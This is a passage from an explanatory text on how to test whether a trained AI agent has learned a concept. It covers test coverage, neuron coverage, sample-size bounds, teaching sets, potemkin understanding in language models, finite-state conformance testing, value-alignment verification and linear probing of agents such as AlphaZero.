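Even complete coverage of the listed features could miss a rule based on a feature the tester left off. If all six materials had grey heads, the agent could pass all 1,200 tests by using the grey-head rule. A study by Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that testers should spend most of their effort on the list. The researchers gave 18 people two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same. People without help tried about three capabilities each and found 2.2 serious bugs on average. People with a list of capabilities tried more than seven and found 5.5. A third group had the list and a tool that generates cases from templates,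 such as every combination of a set of verbs with a set of nouns. Their tests averaged 198 cases each, against 5 for the group with only the list, but they found just 6.2 serious bugs.

With six people in each group, the gap between 5.5 and 6.2 means little. But Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without the templates sometimes tested the right capability and still missed a bug, because their test cases were too similar.

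### Counting activated neurons

A tester may leave something off the list, so a measure of coverage that does not depend on a list would be useful. Programmers have one for ordinary software, called code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. Tests cannot reveal a mistake in lines that never run.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that code coverage is useless for most neural networks. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all of the code. The same arithmetic runs whatever the input, and what the network has learned is in its parameters. They proposed counting neurons, the units that each produce one activation. A battery $T$ covers a neuron if at least one of its tests pushes the neuron's output above a threshold $t$. If $N$ is the set of all neurons, neuron coverage is

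$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

By this measure, the random input that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the network. Pei and colleagues imagined a network that distinguishes faces from cars but classifies any picture with both a nose and a lot of red as a car. Testers would find the mistake only if their pictures included something like a clown. Pei and colleagues hoped that searching for inputs that activate unused neurons would turn up such cases without testers having to think of them.

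DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated neurons earlier inputs had not, and on which several similar networks disagreed, since at least one of them must then be wrong. It found thousands of errors, including a driving network that steered correctly on a photograph of a road but turned towards the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. These results don't show how much activating new neurons helped, because the program was also searching for disagreement.

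Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested more directly whether sets of tests with higher coverage catch more errors. To standard methods for altering an image slightly so that a network gets it wrong, they added a term that makes the altered image activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors caught, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. Coverage also depends on the threshold used. In a six-neuron example, raising it from 0 to 0.75 cut coverage from 67% to 17%.

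Harel-Canada and colleagues found a lack of correlation but did not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warned against making it the goal when generating tests. The errors they counted were all caused by small changes to an image, so the study doesn't settle whether coverage helps find a shortcut like the grey head. However, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Researchers retrained networks on tests chosen for coverage, and the networks' quality did not improve in step with the coverage. Researchers continue to study such measures, for example in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025).

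More basically, full neuron coverage does not show that a battery has tested a concept. A tester could flash coloured screens at the invented agent until all 512 activations had passed the threshold, without ever showing it a pickaxe. Neuron coverage may suggest that a battery has left part of the network idle, but it cannot replace a list of what the concept requires.

### When the agent fails for another reason

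Suppose the agent does not repair a worn bronze pickaxe. It may not treat bronze pickaxes as tools, or it may do so but be unable to find the chest in the dark. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare machines with humans often neglect the second possibility. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested on that knowledge. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to separate the two.

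Removing an obstacle to performance can reveal knowledge or confirm that it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when researchers gave infants a test that required no control of the hands, showing them an object floating without support, the infants stared at it for longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

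Firestone proposes changing the demands of the task to see whether the failure goes away. With the invented agent, a tester can move the bronze pickaxe from the chest to the inventory, light the cave, or allow more time. A better test is to swap the bronze pickaxe for an iron one and change nothing else. If the agent also fails with iron, the difficulty lies in the cave or the chest. If it repairs iron pickaxes everywhere and bronze ones nowhere, darkness is unlikely to explain the failure.

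*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used control tasks in a similar way to test object permanence in the Animal-AI world. It compared agents trained with two learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3, with children, random agents and hand-coded agents on three kinds of object-permanence task and a range of controls. The children did well throughout, so the tasks were feasible, but the trained agents' results were mixed. An agent that fails to fetch food from behind a wall might have forgotten the food or might be bad at walking round walls, and a control with the food in plain view can distinguish between these explanations.

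Several supposed differences between people and image-recognition networks shrank when researchers adjusted the task. Networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to pick from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a short list of labels, participants tended to choose the networks' labels more often than chance.

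Another of Firestone's examples is less useful for judging a trained agent. Many networks recognise objects by texture, so they call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. After researchers retrained networks on images where texture did not help identify the object, they used shape instead, and Firestone concludes that they had always been able to. This is a fair conclusion about what this type of network can learn, but a claim that an agent has a concept is about one saved copy, and retraining produces a different one. If the invented agent learns about bronze during the test, the test does not show that it had the concept beforehand.

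Some failures remain after every adjustment to the test. Firestone describes nine image networks that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People did better, which sharper eyesight couldn't explain, and they chose from the same two answers as the networks. Firestone took this as evidence of a real difference between these networks and people.

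Without some limit, someone who believes the agent has learned the concept could blame every failure on the task. Bieger and Thórisson recommend considering the other abilities a test requires when designing it, and a tester can go further by listing in advance which demands to vary and which results would count as evidence that the agent lacks the concept. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against the opposite unfairness, scoring machines by an inflated idea of what humans can do. The simplest protection is to have some people take the battery too. A language model that recognises a test may also act differently than it does in ordinary use, and varying the demands won't remove that problem if every version still looks like a test.

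## How many tests are enough

Suppose the invented agent passes all 60 tests in the battery that covers every pair of values. The tester would like to conclude that it treats pickaxes as tools in all 1,200 combinations. But the battery left out 1,140 of them, and in each of those the agent may do the right thing or the wrong thing. The number of patterns of behaviour that would have passed is therefore

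$$2^{1140}\approx 10^{343},$$

and only one of them is right everywhere.

Philosophers illustrate this problem with two invented words, "grue" and "quus". In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke describes a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person's sums all fit both addition and "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

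Kripke went on to ask whether any fact about the person settles which operation they meant. A tester's problem is easier, because there is a fact about what the invented agent would do with a bronze pickaxe, and the tester hasn't seen it yet. The grey-head rule is like "grue" in that it agrees with the concept on everything the agent met in training.

Further tests eliminate some of the rules that fit the earlier results, but many remain unless the tester runs every case. To conclude anything about the untested cases, the tester has to make an assumption. The number of tests needed depends on that assumption and on how strong a conclusion the tester wants.

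### A limit on the error rate

The most modest conclusion is that the agent rarely goes wrong. The tester draws situations independently and at random from a fixed source, such as a program that generates levels. If the agent fails in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations from this source, it passes one test with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The tester wants an agent this bad to have at most a small chance $\delta$ of getting through:

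$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\ln\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The inequality reverses in the last step because $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is negative. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the tester needs 59 tests without a failure to rule out an error rate of 5% or more, 299 to rule out 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. For small error rates, the number of tests needed is about $3/\varepsilon$. Raising the confidence takes fewer extra tests than ruling out a lower error rate. For example, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the 299 tests to 459. If the tester stays at 95% confidence but allows one failure, the 299 become 473.

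The 95% confidence level means that an agent with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to have an error rate below 1%, since that also depends on how common worse agents are.

The formula holds only for situations drawn from the same source as the tests. If the level generator never produces a bronze pickaxe, 2,995 passes give no information about how the agent handles one. The tests can also miss failures in rare situations that the source does include. Suppose one situation in 2,000 involves bronze and the agent gets all of those wrong. Its error rate is 0.05%, so it has about a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row.

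The formula also doesn't apply to the battery of 60 tests, even though 60 is more than 59. The tester chose those situations to cover every pair of values, so they are not a random sample. The formula doesn't apply to 299 moments from one long game either, because they resemble each other too closely to count as independent.

Random testing is also a poor way to find a single faulty combination. If the agent fails in exactly one of the 1,200 combinations and the tester draws them with equal probability, the tester needs 3,594 draws for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Running every combination once takes 1,200 tests and is certain to find it, if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation.

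### Ruling out a known class of wrong rules

Some testers want to know which rule the agent follows, and how often it errs is of less interest to them. They have to start from a class of rules that the agent might have learned. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied this situation from a teacher's point of view in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995). A teaching set for a rule is a set of examples, with their answers, that fits this rule and no other rule in the class. If $C$ is the class and $c$ the correct rule, a set of examples $S$ is a teaching set for $c$ when

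$$\text{for every } c'\in C \text{ with } c'\neq c,\ \text{ there is an } x\in S \text{ such that } c'(x)\neq c(x).$$

A tester can use the same examples but withhold the answers. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe this as the difference between machine teaching and machine testing. If the agent's rule is in $C$ and the agent gets every example in $S$ right, its rule must be $c$.

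Suppose 100 pickaxes are numbered in order of wear, from 1 (new) to 100 (nearly broken), and the correct rule is to repair numbers 61 and above. If we know the agent follows some threshold rule, two tests are enough, because an agent that leaves number 60 alone and repairs number 61 must have the right threshold.

Now suppose the agent may also have an upper limit, because it throws the worst pickaxes away, and the correct rule is to repair numbers 61 to 90. The tester then needs four tests, on numbers 60, 61, 90 and 91. If the agent may follow any rule at all, there are $2^{100}$ possible rules and the tester needs all 100 tests, because whichever pickaxe the tester skips, some wrong rule differs from the correct one only there. The number rises from 2 to 100 because the tester can rule out less in advance.

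In the invented agent's battery, each pair of answers to the bronze pickaxe and grey ornament tests fits exactly one of the four rules the tester listed, so the two tests are a teaching set for those rules. But an agent that leaves long-handled things apart would also answer both correctly, as long as the ornament's handle is short. That rule was not on the list, so the two tests don't exclude it.

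### Questions that work for people

Teachers who set exams rely on students making only a limited range of errors. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a definition.

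They start from the set $X$ of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation $f$ assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and $F_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set is a minimal set $S$ of strings such that

$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

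So a keystone set is a teaching set for the correct interpretation within the class of human interpretations, and it stops being one if the teacher drops anything from it.

Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would. If so, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. Their framework justifies testing models with human exams if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations of a concept.

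"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measures how often models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. It covers 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and treats a correct definition as the keystone, the answer that should indicate understanding. Seven language models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then classified examples of the concepts they had defined, generated new examples under given constraints, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

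The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses gets half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 correspond to guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong. The other two rates are simply the share of tasks the models failed, which was 40% for generating and editing. The models therefore made the fewest errors on classification, even though its reported rate is the highest.

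The models also differed widely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generating tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are not estimates for models of late 2026. But one clear case is enough for the argument about exams. If a model defines a concept correctly but cannot use it, the definition is not a keystone for language models.

A definition may not be a keystone for people either, since students often recite definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too little. In a further analysis, they also required correct answers to several classification questions before counting the keystone as passed, then tested the model on ten more questions about the same concept. Longer keystones improved the results only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that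 is right 95% of the time would do so in only about 60% of attempts.

The researchers give examples of failures that someone who understood the concept would avoid, to show that the tasks are not too hard for people. Testing a group of people on the same tasks would have given stronger evidence. Some answers are also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

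In another experiment, they had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. Teaching sets and keystones both assume that whoever answers the questions follows a single rule. A model that contradicts itself has no single rule for any test to identify, and it may fail a question it passed earlier.

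Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic check that needs no human labels. When a model answered a question from a standard exam benchmark correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. However, the check mainly measures inconsistency. In their example, the model correctly works out that two people are third cousins and then rejects its own answer.

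Teachers know which misunderstandings are likely in their students, but nobody has a comparable list for trained agents. If a person with a full inventory leaves two bronze pickaxes apart and stacks everything else, we can be fairly sure they understand the stacking rule. The hypothetical agent that does the same may be responding to long handles instead. A tester could start a list by training many agents from different starting parameters and recording the wrong rules they learn, although the next agent might still learn a wrong rule that isn't on the list.

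### When the agent has a memory

An agent with a memory can respond to the same screen differently depending on what happened earlier, so the tester has to consider sequences of events. Engineers have studied this problem, called conformance testing, since the 1950s, first for circuits and later for communication protocols. They specify the correct behaviour as a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and, for each state and input, a definite output and next state. The tester sends inputs to a sealed device and observes its outputs, and tries to determine whether the device matches the specification on every possible sequence of inputs.

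Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can establish that a device follows its specification. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) give a short argument for this in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a device that follows the specification for the first $N$ inputs and then deviates would pass every test. Such a device needs enough memory to behave differently later, so the tester can exclude it by assuming a limit on the number of states. A set of tests is called $m$-complete if it exposes every faulty device with at most $m$ states.

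Vasilevskii and Chow independently found the best-known way to build such a set in the 1970s. Vaandrager's *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness* explains it using a specification with three states and two inputs, a and b.

| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ (start) | Outputs 0, goes to $s_1$ | Outputs 1, goes to $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | Outputs 1, goes to $s_0$ | Outputs 1, goes to $s_2$ |
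| $s_2$ | Outputs 0, goes to $s_0$ | Outputs 1, goes to $s_1$ |

The tester first finds a way to reach each state. The device starts in $s_0$, input a takes it to $s_1$, and input b takes it to $s_2$. The tester also needs an input sequence whose output is different for each state. The sequence aa works because it produces 01 from $s_0$, 10 from $s_1$ and 00 from $s_2$.

If the device has at most three states, it is enough to go to each state, try each input there, and then apply aa to identify the state the device ended up in. After the tester drops every test that is the beginning of a longer one, four remain: aaaa, abaa, baaa and bbaa. The tester restarts the device before each test. The test abaa exposes Vaandrager's example of a faulty device, which outputs 011 on aba instead of 010.

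If the device might have $k$ extra states, the tester has to try every sequence of up to $k+1$ inputs from each state before applying aa. For this specification, that leaves $2^{k+2}$ tests, which is 4 with no extra states, 8 with one and 4,096 with ten. In general, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

This is a serious obstacle because, as Vaandrager and Melse point out, each yes-or-no variable added to a device's memory can double its number of states. If the invented agent carries 20 yes-or-no facts from one moment to the next, it can be in $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ states, so the tester could hardly justify a small value of $m$.

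No choice of tests can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis prove this in *Black Box Checking* (1999) using combination locks, which are machines with $n$ states in a row. In every state but the last, one symbol moves the lock forward and any other symbol sends it back to the start. In the last state, it accepts no further input. Until someone enters the whole code, the lock behaves exactly like a device that accepts every input.

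A lock with $n$ states and $p$ symbols has a code of $n-1$ symbols, so there are $p^{\,n-1}$ possible codes. A tester cannot rule out a lock without trying its code. For locks with seven states and 10 symbols, the tester therefore has to try $10^6=1{,}000{,}000$ sequences.

The invented agent could contain a similar fault. It might leave pickaxes apart except after one particular run of six events, where each event can be one of ten kinds. If the events are random, a test with a run of six has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the fault. That is acceptable if the tester only wants an error rate below 0.1%, but the fault would still make it false to claim that the agent always follows the rule. If someone might cause those six events on purpose, the error rate in random play is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail.

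A tester can limit how far away the unexpected states are, rather than how many states there are. Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state is at most $k$ inputs away from a point the tester already knows how to reach. This allows for much larger devices. For example, a model of the software that manages internet connections in FreeBSD, an operating system, has 55 states and 13 inputs. With $k=2$, the assumption allows for faulty versions with up to 9,309 states. Vaandrager and Melse prove that two established methods of generating tests, one of which includes Vasilevskii and Chow's as a special case, catch every faulty version that the assumption allows.

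The number of tests still grows exponentially in $k$. At $k=2$, the tests can still miss the lock with a six-symbol code if the tester knows only the lock's starting state, because its last state is six inputs away. Vaandrager and Melse leave it to future experiments to determine how often faults in real systems satisfy the assumption.

For small specifications, a complete set of tests can be practical. In 2012, a student named Arjan Blom found a serious security flaw in a card reader that customers of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO used to authorise payments. He had not tested the reader systematically. Its specification has three states and five inputs, and Vaandrager shows that Vasilevskii and Chow's method produces 18 tests for it, one of which reveals the flaw. Vaandrager also shows that 13 of these tests would be enough.

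These methods assume that the tester can tell exactly which output occurred. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) deals with devices whose outputs are noisy or continuous, such as a thermostat that reports a temperature. Suppose the tester accepts any reading within 0.5 degrees of the correct one. If one state should report 19.0 and another 19.8, the correct readings differ by more than 0.5 degrees, but a reading of 19.4 is acceptable for both, so it doesn't show which state the device is in.

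Hierons and Mousavi show that the standard methods can miss faults under these conditions. They restore the guarantee with a stricter test of whether two states differ, but they still need a limit on the number of states. A related difficulty is that many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, so the tester has to repeat each sequence and compare how often each action occurs.

Two other standard assumptions are easier to meet with a trained agent. Lee and Yannakakis's *Conformance Testing* requires that the device not change during the tests, and Vasilevskii and Chow's method also needs a reliable way to restart the device. A tester working with one saved copy of the invented agent can keep its parameters fixed and restart it at will.

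Lee and Yannakakis also describe a much easier case, in which the device can report its current state without changing it. If the reports are reliable and the device has no extra states, the tester only has to try each input once in each state and read the report before and after. For their example, with three states and two inputs, a sequence of six inputs is enough. A trained agent does not report its state this way, but a reliable map from its internal state to the specification's states would serve the same purpose.

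### Verifying an agent's values with two queries

Under strong enough assumptions, a tester can verify an agent in infinitely many environments with a fixed number of tests. Brown and colleagues prove a result of this kind about values. They want a sort of driving test that shows whether a robot's behaviour serves a person's reward function $R$. They call a robot aligned to within $\varepsilon$ if, from every state $s$, its behaviour $\pi'$ earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best possible behaviour, as measured by the person's rewards:

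$$V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi'}(s)\le\varepsilon.$$

They assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses actions that maximise some reward function $R'$ of its own. Its behaviour in one situation is therefore evidence about $R'$, which determines its behaviour in others.

One of their examples is a robot on a small island. The person's reward is 50 for reaching a green cell, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue one. Suppose that the robot's rewards also depend only on the colours, with unknown weights $w'$. If it prefers route $B$ to route $A$, then

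$$w'\cdot\bigl(\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)\bigr)>0,$$

where $\Phi$ records how often a route visits each colour, with less weight on later visits. Each preference rules out some of the possible weights. Two preferences are enough here. The robot must prefer going to the green cell over visiting more white cells, and prefer white cells over blue ones. Any weights that satisfy both lead to the behaviour that the person wants. This works in the same way as the threshold example, where two tests were enough because the class of possible rules was so restricted.

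The more general result holds even without known features such as colours. It assumes that the tester can construct any environment and see the robot's policy in it, meaning what the robot would do in every state. Two such queries determine whether a rational robot is aligned to within $\varepsilon$ in all environments with the same states and reward function, even if they differ in the available actions, the effects of those actions and where the robot starts.

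Part of the proof is that small differences in reward can do only limited damage. Let $\gamma$, which is less than 1, be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If $R$ and $R'$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in any state, the total value of any policy under the two reward functions differs by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2}\,\bigl(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots\bigr)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

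The robot's policy is the best one under $R'$. Switching from $R'$ to $R$ can lower its score by up to $\varepsilon/2$ and raise the score of the person's preferred policy by up to $\varepsilon/2$, so under $R$ the robot's policy is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the person's.

The test needs only two queries, but each answer contains the robot's choice in every state, and in a large game nobody could collect that by watching the robot play. The test still takes fewer queries than working out the robot's reward function, which requires a number of such queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

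The assumption about rationality is also a strong one, because it requires a single fixed reward function to explain what the robot does in every environment. In just one environment, any behaviour is rational if the robot's reward is the same whatever it does. Trained agents may not meet the stronger requirement. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the part of the network that estimated future reward had learned a different shortcut from the part that chose actions.

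The guarantees weaken with fewer assumptions. Brown and colleagues also ran tests in a simulated driving task, where they learned the person's values from preferences between routes. With a simulated person, one six-question test correctly classified every reward function in their evaluation. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

If the tester can only watch the agent's actions and cannot assume that the agent is rational, exact verification is impossible with any finite number of observations. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that acts at random. If every state offers four actions and only one is right, the robot passes ten tests about once in a million attempts. More tests reduce this chance but never to zero.

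The difficulty disappears in a game with finitely many states if the tester can read the probability of every action in each state. The tester can then find any wrong action with a probability above zero without waiting for the agent to take it. If a network computes these probabilities and chooses its actions at random from them, anyone who can run the network can read them.

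## Reading the concept from the agent's internal states

An agent's action probabilities are easy to read because its designers gave each action its own output. The invented agent has no output for "tool", so a researcher has to look for the concept in its 512 activations. The information requirement in the pickaxe claim is only that these activations distinguish pickaxes and shovels from dirt and sticks. The weakest kind of structural map, which returns a single yes or no and preserves no relations between facts, is enough to check this.

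Researchers build such a map by training a probe. For the invented agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Let the agent play, and label each moment from the game's own records: $y=1$ if the item in hand is a tool and $y=0$ if it is not.
2. Record the internal state $h$, a list of 512 numbers, at each of those moments.
3. Train the probe to predict $y$ from $h$ in some of the games, without changing the agent's parameters.
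4. Test the probe on other games.
5. Compare its score with controls, such as the score of a probe trained on random labels.

The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(h)=\sigma(w_1h_1+\dots+w_{512}h_{512}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. The probe outputs "tool" when $p(h)$ is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the sum is positive. A linear probe can do little more than add up what the agent has already computed, whereas a more flexible probe could learn to compute the concept itself. For example, a large network could learn to recognise pickaxes from the pixels of the screen, so it would succeed on any internal state that still contained the picture.

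The test in step 4 needs separate games because neighbouring moments in one game are almost identical. If the researcher split the moments at random, the test set would contain near copies of the probe's training examples.

### Two hundred facts about capture the flag

The study that Ruiz cited applied this procedure on a large scale. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and every game uses a new, randomly generated map. The agents received only the picture on their own screen and the game's points, and they trained for about 450,000 games.

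To test what information an agent's internal states contained, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions and applied each to five moments, ranging from 20 frames before the current one to 20 frames after it. The resulting 200 questions included whether the agent was carrying the flag, whether it had recently seen its teammate and whether it would soon enter the opponents' base. The researchers trained a linear probe for each question on 4.5 million game situations and kept whole games together when they divided the data.

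Each probe's score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false. Guessing therefore scores 50%. For the fact "both flags are stray", meaning that both were lying dropped away from their bases, the AUC was 91% for the main agent and 70% for a baseline agent trained by playing against itself.

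Jaderberg and colleagues also repeated the measurement at several points in training, which is close to what Ruiz wanted for the pickaxe. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation.

The agent came to represent one of the later facts with a single neuron, which was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many neurons, but by around 200,000 games a single neuron was enough to represent it. To find such neurons, the researchers recorded 100 games and searched for the one neuron and one threshold that best separated moments when a fact was true from moments when it was false. They called a neuron "distinctly selective" if this rule was more than 97% accurate. The main agent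 had four such neurons and the baseline agent had two.

Jaderberg and colleagues counted an agent as having "knowledge" of a fact if a linear probe could decode the fact from the agent's internal state "with sufficient accuracy". They did not say how much accuracy is sufficient, so it is unclear whether the baseline agent, for which the probe was 70% accurate, knew that both flags were stray. An agent can also meet this definition without using the information.

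The definition also doesn't distinguish a fact the agent has worked out from one it has copied from the screen, which included a display of flag status. The researchers measured which parts of the picture most affected a neuron that tracked whether an opponent had the flag. At first the opponents affected it most, but after someone tagged the flag carrier, the on-screen information mattered more. The display alone cannot explain the gap between 91% and 70%, because the baseline agent played the same game.

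As Jaderberg and colleagues stressed, nobody had trained the agents to model these facts, but the training gave the agents a reason to track some of them. The main agent's internal reward started with a positive weight on a teammate picking up the flag, so information about the teammate would have helped it predict its own reward.

### When a fact is rarely true

AUC is a better score than accuracy for facts like "both flags are stray", which may be true only rarely. Suppose a fact about the invented agent, such as "the pickaxe in hand is nearly broken", is true at 50 of 1,000 moments. A probe that always answers no is 95% accurate without using the internal state.

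Now take a probe that finds 40 of the 50 true cases and gives a false alarm in 95 of the 950 others. It is right $40+855=895$ times, so its accuracy is only 89.5%, although it is clearly the more informative of the two. Averaging the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false ones corrects this:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{40}{50}+\frac{855}{950}\right)=85\%,\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0}{50}+\frac{950}{950}\right)=50\%.$$

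The corrected score doesn't show how often a probe's positive predictions are right. The better probe made 135 positive predictions, and only 40 were correct, or about 30%. Anyone using the probe as an alarm during play would also need to know that figure.

The 97% threshold for single neurons was based on plain accuracy, so it is demanding only for facts that are neither very rare nor very common. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted how strongly these neurons responded in different situations, which is better evidence that they were selective.

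### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in its network. They took many of their definitions from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with explicit formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more themselves. Stockfish's code therefore had the same role as Luanti's item rules in the pickaxe claim.

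For each concept, they trained a separate probe on each of the network's 20 layers, which are successive stages in its computation, and on many saved copies from different points in training. The training data were up to 100,000 positions from human games, and the test used 30,000 others. If $c_i$ is the value of the concept in position $i$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(g(h_i)-c_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|,$$

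where $g$ is the probe. The second term penalises large weights, so the probe can rely on only a small share of the layer's 16,384 activations. Many of the concepts are numbers rather than yes-or-no facts. For these the probe leaves out $\sigma$, and the score is

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(c_i-g(h_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i(c_i-\bar c)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always outputs the average value $\bar c$.

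The researchers compared these scores with three baselines. They trained probes on the network's raw input, on the activations of an untrained network, and on random labels. The first two are necessary because the position on the board already determines every concept on the list. If $x$ is the input and $h$ is any later internal state, then

$$I(Z;h)\le I(Z;x),$$

so no layer can add information about a concept $Z$ in the sense of mutual information. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared this to encrypting a picture, which loses no information but makes the picture much harder to understand. What the layers can do is put the information into a form that a simple reader can use. An untrained network that preserved everything on the screen would have high mutual information with "tool", so for the invented agent the information requirement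 should mean that a linear probe does better on the trained network than on the input or an untrained copy.

For many chess concepts, the scores stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. They usually increased over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. Stockfish's overall score for a position was among the hardest concepts to predict, but the probes predicted it with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from step 64,000.

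AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, it adopted many standard opening moves. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between saved copies before seeing the other results. He judged that the copy from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of piece values, while the copy from step 32,000 understood them well. The later copy won all 100 of their games.

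These results give a rough answer to the kind of question Ruiz asked, because there is no particular value of $r^2$ at which a concept becomes present. McGrath and colleagues thought a sharp jump during training was stronger evidence than a high score alone, but they presented this as an intuition.

An imperfect score can also mean that the network's version of the concept differs from the definition. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for this, because a separate part of the program calculates exchanges to the end. If the invented agent treated nearly broken pickaxes as rubbish, a probe for "tool" might make most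 of its errors on worn pickaxes, and those errors would be more informative than the average score.

*Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) repeated the exercise on small boards, where training takes much less computation. It probed for four concepts, using 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each. On a four-by-five board, a material advantage became decodable first, followed by threats to the opponent's queen and then threats of checkmate. Whether the player was in check was only weakly decodable throughout, although the agent seemed to play as well as possible. The agent may not have needed the concept, or it may have represented it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

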